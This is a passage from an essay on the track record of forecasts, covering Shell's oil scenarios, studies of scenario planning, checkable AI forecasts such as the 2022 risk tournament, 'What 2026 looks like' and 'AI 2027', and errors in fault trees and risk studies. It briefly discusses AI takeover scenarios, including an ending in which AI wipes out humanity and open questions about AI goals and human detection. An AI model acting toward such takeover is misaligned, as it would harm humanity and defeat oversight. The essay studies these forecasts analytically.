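To find what was predictable in the oil market, Shell's team studied what each country would want. At the expected rates of growth, Iran's reserves would begin to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, and oil in the ground was safer than money losing value in a bank. Indonesia had a large population and needed the money but lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. American oil production had peaked, and Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year. Wack concluded that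 producers would gain control of the market whatever else happened. Nobody could say when this would happen, how far prices would rise or how governments would respond.

The next step was to build a few internally consistent futures around those uncertainties. In September 1972 Wack presented six to the directors, in two families. In the A family, a shortage arrived around 1975, when an agreement on oil prices was due for renegotiation. In one version companies solved the problem, in another governments intervened, and in the third nobody solved it. The B family had no shortage, and Wack included it mainly to show the directors what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

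One B scenario required ten years of slow growth, which voters would not accept. Another, the "three-miracles" scenario, could happen only if producers pumped as much as consumers wanted, no war or accident interrupted supply, and every promising region yielded large discoveries at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in four of them would be below 1%. This calculation, which engineers also use for an AND gate in a fault tree, discredited a reassuring forecast.

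In 1973 the team dropped the B family and added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

Wack said he wanted to change what managers took for granted. He thought they made sensible decisions within a mental model of the world, and that a report would have no effect unless it changed that model. He later called six scenarios far too many. Shell cut the number to three, found that managers chose the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 usually wrote two.

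Wack and Newland did not attach probabilities to their scenarios, a choice that planners still debate. But calling an event predetermined amounts to giving it a probability close to 100%. Wack wrote of the 1973 scenarios that "we knew it would happen", so it is fair to check this part of the work as a forecast.

### What the scenarios said before October 1973

| Document | Price of oil per barrel |
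|---|---|
| Probabilistic paper, January 1971 | at most $2.75 by 1975 |
| Highest scenario, January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Price after the embargo | about $11 |

The highest scenario was much closer to the actual price than the forecast was, but the price still rose to nearly twice the scenario's level. The usual account is more flattering to the planners. In *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003), the journalist Art Kleiner writes that they were warning of a price as high as $10 in 1972 and early 1973. Wack may have said so in conversation, but the scenario book itself gives $6.15. Jefferson's claim that he privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12 also calls for caution, because he reported it decades later.

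In the A family of scenarios, Shell's planners put the oil crisis in 1975, about two years too late, and in the January 1973 book they said only that it would come before 1980. They correctly identified the underlying cause: consumers had come to depend on producers who had reasons to hold back oil. They did not foresee the war that set off the embargo, but for a company deciding whether to build refineries, the war mattered less than the underlying cause.

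Other oil companies saw the danger too. Andersson mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC, the producers' cartel, would constrain supply, and Turnbull notes that other companies also warned governments of shortages. Even Kleiner says that everybody in the industry knew change was coming and nobody was prepared to do anything about it. Any advantage Shell had must therefore have come from acting earlier.

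### Which decisions changed

Wack thought he had won over many of Shell's managers in 1972, but in the following months he found that no more than a third of the company's most important decision centres were preparing for the A family of scenarios. He had good reason to report a higher figure, so this one is probably not an underestimate.

Refining provides the clearest example of preparation. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *Case study*, describe the reasoning of Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries. Customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas, but nothing could replace petrol in a car. So if crude became expensive, Shell should sell less heavy oil and convert more of it into lighter fuels by cracking it. The equipment was very costly and would pay off only if light fuels became much more valuable than heavy ones. The idea seems to have been Choufoer's own,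 but the scenarios gave him an argument for the investment, and the policy became extremely profitable when prices rose. The story comes from a book by Kees van der Heijden, who later ran Shell's scenario team.

Shell's scenarios also encouraged an investment that failed. In 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. One of the 1971 scenarios had predicted a larger share for coal and nuclear power, and Jimmy Davidson, then Shell's head of planning, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought it out in 1981. Kleiner suggests that the scenarios might have saved Shell from other very expensive failed investments in those years. The planners correctly expected oil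 to become expensive, but they overestimated how easily nuclear power could replace it.

Most of the change came after October 1973. According to Wack, the embargo convinced the remaining doubters, and Shell gave its national companies more freedom in how they responded. Jefferson reports that in 1975 he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that a rise in orders came from customers restocking, not from a market recovery. In 1981, he says, he used the "Hard Times" scenario to argue successfully against expanding Shell's European refineries. He thinks the scenarios influenced investment mainly by reducing unfounded optimism.

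Shell's brochure claims gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them, but it gives no calculation. Any oil company could cut its investment once prices had risen, so only the gain from cutting sooner would count as a benefit of the scenarios.

### Can the scenarios explain Shell's rise?

In the late 1960s, Forbes called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the large oil companies because its finances were relatively weak. Kleiner reports that Shell later became one of the industry's two leaders, and gives the energy crisis scenarios some of the credit. Exxon, the other leader, did not employ Wack.

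Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, along with past and present executives. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, despite what they called the mythology about the 1970s. Wilkinson had worked on the scenarios and Kupers had been a senior executive at Shell, so neither had an obvious motive to play down the achievement. They thought scenarios did help managers question their assumptions and adapt quickly in a crisis, which may well be true but is hard to test.

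Historians disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its authority in the 1980s through the business of "thought leadership" and the charisma of people like Wack. Turnbull agrees that Wack's reputation owed much to later publicity, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenario work did influence Shell.

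Andersson and Turnbull also show that Shell wanted to influence others with its scenarios. In 1973 the planners urged the governments of oil-importing countries to save energy, hoping this would weaken the producers' position and make governments less likely to interfere with oil companies. A company that uses a scenario to lobby has an interest in making one future look alarming and another attractive. Shell's warning about producers was sound, but readers of a published scenario should still ask what its authors want them to do.

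### Later hits and misses

In 1979 a revolution in Iran led to a second oil crisis, and the price rose as high as $37 a barrel. Shell says in its brochure that scenarios helped it anticipate the crisis, but the evidence for this is thin. One of three scenarios from 1977 included conflict in the Middle East. The June 1978 book mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, but this passing mention was much less specific than the analysis behind the 1972 scenarios. Jefferson says that he had expected the Shah's overthrow since 1976 and that only one colleague on the team agreed. He calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who missed the danger, though he is praising his own foresight at his colleagues' expense.

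The planners did better with the fall in oil prices that began at the end of 1985. Jefferson's team in Europe had described a sharp rise followed by a fall as early as November 1979. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) reports that a scenario from the early 1980s called "Next Wave" had the oil price falling to $18 by 1986 or 1987. "Next Wave" was one of the few Shell scenarios that gave both a price and a date, and it was close on the date. But Wilkinson and Kupers found that top managers largely ignored the planners' scenarios of world growth and shifting power in the 1980s, partly because they seemed remote from the energy business.

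Cornelius and colleagues also count the collapse of the Soviet Union as a success for Shell's scenario planning. In the "Devolution" scenario, Central and Eastern Europe would open up gradually because it needed technology and consumer goods. The direction was right, and Shell later opened refineries there. However, a company expecting a gradual opening would have been only partly ready for the end of the Soviet state.

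In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility, in the North Sea, and its reputation suffered badly. Its planners had understood this kind of danger for years, but the company failed to apply their warning to the project. In a 1979 document on public opposition to large industrial projects, quoted by Andersson, they advised managers to "get involved early on issues". Their 1989 scenario "Sustainable World" put the environment at the top of the political agenda.

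In its 1998 scenarios, Shell assumed that globalisation, free markets and new technology would keep advancing, and considered only how people would adapt. Soon afterwards, violent protests against globalisation disrupted world trade talks in Seattle. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, admitted in 2005 that Shell's scenario team had underestimated this backlash, China's rise and the scale of terrorism. According to the later brochure, scenarios had prepared Shell for the impact of terrorism and globalisation.

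In 2008 Shell published two scenarios of world energy to 2050, "Scramble" and "Blueprints". Millett (2011), in *Thinking long-term*, points out that they missed that year's record oil price and the recession, as well as BP's oil spill in 2010. A computer model built for the same work also failed to allow for the American shale gas boom. Shell replied that the main trends, such as population growth and rising demand for energy, had not changed. This is a reasonable defence of a forty-year study, but managers budgeting for 2009 needed more than long-term trends. The team used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession and gave the executive committee new scenarios within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, when the crisis had already begun. Millett says that these scenarios influenced decisions in 2009 and 2010.

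The brochure makes a similar claim about the Arab uprisings of early 2011. It says that a review called "Signals & Signposts", which it dates to late 2010, had highlighted political tension in the developing world. Millett dates the review's release to February 2011, when the uprisings were under way.

Wilkinson and Kupers counted 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013. Even two scenarios per round would make 68 futures, so some were bound to resemble later events. The 1972 set stands out because the planners argued for one family of futures and ruled out the other in advance.

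### Does scenario planning improve company performance?

One company's experience cannot show whether scenario planning works, so researchers have compared many companies. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. Phadnis (2017) objects that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

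For the most ambitious study, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) invited 467 European companies with revenues above €100 million to complete a questionnaire in autumn 2008. Of these, 135 replied, 83 of them with usable answers. Some questions covered how well the company noticed change, interpreted it and acted on it, and the researchers took the weakest of the three as its level of foresight. Others covered how complex and how volatile its surroundings were, and they took the higher of those two scores as its need for foresight. They called companies "vigilant" if the two levels matched, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if foresight fell short, and "neurotic" if it exceeded the need. Seven years later they compared the companies' results, which Rohrbeck (2018) summarised in lecture slides.

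| Group | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 12% | 25% |
| Vigilant companies | 16% | 75% |
| The other three groups | 9% to 10% | −6% to 38% |

In *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a summary for Aarhus University, Schrøder (2018) reported that vigilant companies were 33% more profitable than average and had a 200% higher growth rate. Both figures are correct but sound larger than they are. The first is a difference of four percentage points, and the second means that market value grew three times as much. Schrøder also reported that only one company in five prepared systematically. If the vigilant group was that small, it included about 14 to 17 companies, and two or three exceptional ones could have changed its average substantially.

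Phadnis's objection still applies despite the seven-year delay. In an invented example, 50 companies always earn 16% and another 50 always earn 8%, whatever they do. Twenty of the richer companies and five of the poorer ones can afford a foresight team and set one up. The companies with teams will then average 14.4% and the rest 11.2%, even though the teams achieve nothing, and the gap will be the same seven years later. Growth in market value is a better measure because it starts from each company's value in 2008. But well-managed companies may both grow faster and do more planning, and autumn 2008 was an unusual starting point because it fell during a financial crisis.

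The study's questionnaire also covered many practices besides scenarios. The "neurotic" companies were less profitable than the vigilant ones, so the results do not suggest that more planning is always better. The respondents were managers in fields such as innovation and foresight, who were rating practices close to their own work.

Companies use scenario planning despite limited evidence that it works. In a survey by the consulting firm Bain, 65% of companies expected to use it in 2011. A more recent article, *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, says its research was needed because there was no clear and consistent evidence that scenario planning makes organisations more agile, only claims based on practical observation and anecdote. Controlled experiments could separate the effect of the method from the quality of the company, but Phadnis found only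 three that tested the effect of scenario planning on managers' judgement, and all the participants were students.

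## AI forecasts and AI scenarios that can already be checked

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has resolved yet, because the main ones run to 2030, 2050 or 2100. But the same forecasters also predicted nearer events, such as test scores, company revenues and export controls, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. About half were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons and then revised them in teams, over four stages.

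The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted how the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and they scored higher the closer their predictions came.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe.

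| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' estimates were about six times the other group's for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For 2030, they were 35 times as high for catastrophe and 200 times as high for extinction. Waiting until 2030 is still unlikely to settle the dispute, because both groups were almost certain that no catastrophe would happen by then.

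The two groups argued for four months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but neither materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. This does not clearly favour the superforecasters, since Hadshar points out that they scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts, and they predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did.

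The experts were not a representative sample of their professions either. Readers commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. In a separate survey of the public, also discussed in the comments, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities, but the organisers had not tested how much the wording affected them.

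### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI's report on the results, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
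| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more severely. The result on any one of the four questions favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the four questions were independent, the combined results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to a single test than to four.

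The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

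The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This removes one argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates, but it doesn't support the experts' high ones.

Their surprise at AI progress might lead the superforecasters to raise their estimates of AI risk, and a survey at the end of the tournament suggests by how much. Participants were asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

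A 2023 follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, had a similar result. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. They looked for questions about the near future whose answers would narrow this gap, but the best one they found was expected to narrow it by only about one point.

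### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Specialists have underestimated AI in their own field too. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

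Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

By their own answers, the experts should have put the risk at 1.5%, not 0.3%, because their estimates depended on a belief about AI that was already out of date. This doesn't establish that the true risk is 1.5%, since an expert who had expected AI to take much longer to pass the test might also conclude that the test was easier than it looked, or that passing it mattered less.

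A later experiment gives some reason for caution about the higher figure. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the share of novices who completed all three core tasks with forecasts made beforehand.

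| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups of about equal size, roughly five people succeeded in one and four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but a success rate of 27% would have meant about twenty people. The forecasters overestimated AI in this case, and those who knew most about virology were furthest off.

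Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would answer hard questions about laboratory work, but overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do the work. Forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting both, and success with the first is little evidence of success with the second. After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected later models to help more.

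Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been the most pessimistic about AI progress, with AI experts less so. Todd's own forecast had been too slow. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

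### *What 2026 looks like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. It contains no probabilities. Kokotajlo wrote what he found most plausible for 2022, assumed it was true, did the same for 2023, and so on. He fully expected events to diverge quickly from the story.

The table sorts some of his main predictions. "Early" means that the event happened sooner than he predicted.

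| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies train chatbots that people enjoy and will pay for | 2022 | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a paid version followed | Correct |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | American controls began in late 2022 | Early |
| Excitement fades and chatbot use grows more slowly | 2024 | Investment and use kept growing fast | Wrong |
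| Kamala Harris wins the presidency | 2024 | Donald Trump won | Wrong |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | AI reached this level in late 2022 | Early |
| Developers improve AI by letting it work longer before answering | 2025 | Companies began selling such models in late 2024 | Correct |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Coding agents were widely used by 2025 | Correct |
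| AI propaganda divides the internet into rival territories | 2026 | No such division appeared | Wrong |
| Nobody can show whether chatbots have feelings | 2026 | The question remains open | Uncheckable as to the feelings themselves |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists his errors on chip controls, the game Diplomacy and propaganda. The writer, Scott Alexander, was about to publish a scenario with Kokotajlo and so had an interest in grading him well. Kokotajlo still deserves credit for the general direction. In 2021 he predicted paid chatbots, a chip war, longer reasoning and then working assistants, which was an unusual set of predictions at the time, and they came true in roughly that order.

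Kokotajlo was less accurate about causes. In the story, engineers build the assistants of 2026 with technology developed for Diplomacy. In a later comment, he admitted that the real Diplomacy result came sooner than he had expected but was less general. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the broad ranking was more accurate than the detailed sequence.

The published text also understates the state of AI in 2026. It describes assistants, companions and propaganda, but says very little about AI speeding up AI research, which became the year's most important development for anyone worried about catastrophe. Kokotajlo later disclosed that an unfinished chapter had AI taking over in 2027, and that when he wrote the story he thought the most transformative changes would probably begin around 2029. Since he didn't publish the chapter in 2021, it can't count as a public prediction from that year.

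### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published another scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending the company slows down and people keep control, and in the other it races ahead and AI wipes out humanity.

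The authors considered 2027, the date in the title, the most likely single year for this, but their median estimates were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific course of events can be useful even when it is unlikely.

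Many of the predictions in *AI 2027* are precise enough to grade, which is rare for a scenario. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and on an August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable | Broadly so, though coding agents may have been more reliable | Correct |
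| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Correct |
| Score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% by then, 81% by the end of the year | Late |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Late |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August | Wrong so far |
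| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months on one index | Roughly correct |
| AI takes over, or people narrowly keep control | Set in 2027 and later | Uncheckable yet |

The authors summarised the results by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. They had expected the score on the programming test to rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose 2.5 points, about a fifth as much. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. Across all categories, the authors estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

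They then used this figure to adjust the dates. The dramatic part of the story begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the speed, the same progress takes 32 months, which moves the start to the end of 2027. A similar calculation moves superintelligence to mid-2029. The method assumes that reality is following the same path as the story, only more slowly. If AI progress stalled for good at some stage, the stall would for a long time look like a delay under this method.

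The choice of measurements also affects the grade. One important measure is the length, in human working time, of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure matched the forecast's central model almost exactly but was only 66% as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. The lower grade is fairer because readers could see only the published curve.

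In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. Some of the increase reflected faster progress, but they had also dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for the programming test on which actual progress had lagged furthest behind. Removing that test would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed.

They called the section on China "more of a miss" and judged that AI companies were less secure than the story had described. They said their largest error was about public attention to AI, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly.

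### The acceleration of late 2026

The central claim of *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on how far this had gone at one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

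*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the scenario in *AI 2027*. It converted METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. By that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario in November, although the same group had judged it slower than the scenario in August. Both results can be right, because the August figure averaged many measurements, including valuations and public opinion, while the November figure concerned only AI's effect on the pace of AI research.

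The November figure is much less certain than "five months ahead" suggests. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up were 1.3 times and AI's share of it were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, and the lead over the story would probably disappear. The estimate also covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, many people doubted in April 2025 that anything of this kind would happen by 2026, and METR, a careful outside evaluator with access to internal data, now thinks it has.

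The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A new update followed in November, and all its authors forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

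Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and publishing each change lets readers follow it. But shifts of several years within a few months also show that the latest date is unreliable. They make it harder to assign credit too, because if AI does automate its own research in 2027, the scenario will have been right and the medians its authors held in early 2026 will have been too late.

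### How much credit the scenario writers deserve

People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 story because it closely matched later events. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred people each wrote a five-year story about AI and that each had a 2% chance of matching events this closely by luck. There would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded, and that story would become famous. The real number of comparable stories seems to have been much smaller. Kokotajlo had challenged future critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. *AI 2027* is a better test because it was well known before anyone could check it against events.

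Other forecasters who publish their results have mixed records. The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 were correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade. These scores can't be used to rank the forecasters, because each chose different questions and some chose easier ones. Comparing *AI 2027* with the 2022 tournament also can't show whether scenarios or probabilities work better for AI. The tournament's participants made their forecasts three years earlier, on questions someone else had set, while the scenario writers chose their own subjects and knew about the progress in between.

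It is also hard to draw conclusions about catastrophe from these successes. Kokotajlo noticed that many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the 2021 story plausible. When both sides of a dispute accept a prediction, its success doesn't show which side is right. He replied that these readers had not thought the story through, and asked them to name an ability that AI would need to accelerate research or take over and that was not already in the story, at least in a weak form. METR's estimate is good evidence for the research part of his argument.

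The part about takeover depends on further questions, such as what goals AI systems acquire in training and whether people would notice a danger and stop it. The graded predictions provide hardly any evidence about those goals. The record on human responses is discouraging, because many of the worst misses in both stories were about how people and governments would behave, from the effects of propaganda to China's AI policy.

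## How probability estimates go wrong

An accident may suggest that an estimate was too low, but it seldom shows why. Researchers have learned more from experiments on how people read fault trees and from exercises in which several teams assess the same plant. The results help explain some of the failures at Fukushima, at NASA and in the reactor studies.

### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Their full tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics was shown this tree and asked to imagine 100 cars that would not start and divide them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

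The second group should have moved every car from the missing branches to "all other problems". If, hypothetically, the first group put 40 cars on those three branches and 5 under other problems, the second group should have put 45 under other problems. In the experiment, mechanics made only about half the necessary adjustment, and students made even less. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a cause more important when the tree split it into two branches. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, confirmed that people who know more about a subject are less biased but still do not adjust fully.

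This is a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to add an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, because it relies on a judgement that people make poorly. A PRA team differs from the mechanics in the experiment because it spends months or years looking for missing branches, while they only glanced at a drawing. But a manager or regulator who reads the finished tree is in much the same position as the second group of mechanics. Someone shown the old list of earthquakes off Fukushima would have had little reason to suspect that it left out the kind that struck in 2011.

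### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

If the method determined the answer, different analysts would get similar results for the same plant. European researchers have tested this more than once. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes an early exercise on an ammonia store that aimed to compare methods and measure uncertainties. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports in detail the results of a second exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

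Seven teams from companies, universities and government bodies assessed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for loading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Six estimated frequencies for an agreed list of accidents. The table shows some of the results, along with the spread reported in the project's final summary, which seems to include later work in which the teams shared more of their assumptions.

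| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest | Same ratio in final summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |
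| Refrigerated tank bursts | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 | 33 |

The ten-inch pipe shows how such gaps arise. One team counted 100 metres of pipe, while others counted 800 or 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed continuous use, and that choice alone changes the frequency by a factor of 438. Neither disagreement was about how often pipes break, and a call to the plant might have settled both. In the final summary, the ratio for this pipe was only 6.

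Common assumptions did little to narrow the gap between the teams' estimates for the loading arms. The teams had taken failure rates from different databases and considered different causes of failure. For pipes and tanks, some teams took different numbers from the same database. Narukawa and colleagues suspected something similar when they compared Japanese and American reactors. But the ammonia exercise covered only one plant, so real differences in safety could not explain the gap.

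The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration of ammonia would spread if a ship's tank burst ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues thought that scientists understood most of the physics well, and that the largest source of uncertainty was probably how each team defined and simplified the accident. They found that these differences very strongly affected decisions about where people may build near such a plant.

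A single team would not have noticed most of this. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of safety systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The Lewis Committee had also criticized the Reactor Safety Study's error bands as too narrow. An error range usually covers the uncertainty in the numbers a team put into its model, but not the chance that another competent team would have built a different model.

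### When the argument itself is wrong

A more general problem affects very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can give only the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

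where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first term comes to just under one in a billion and the second to one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

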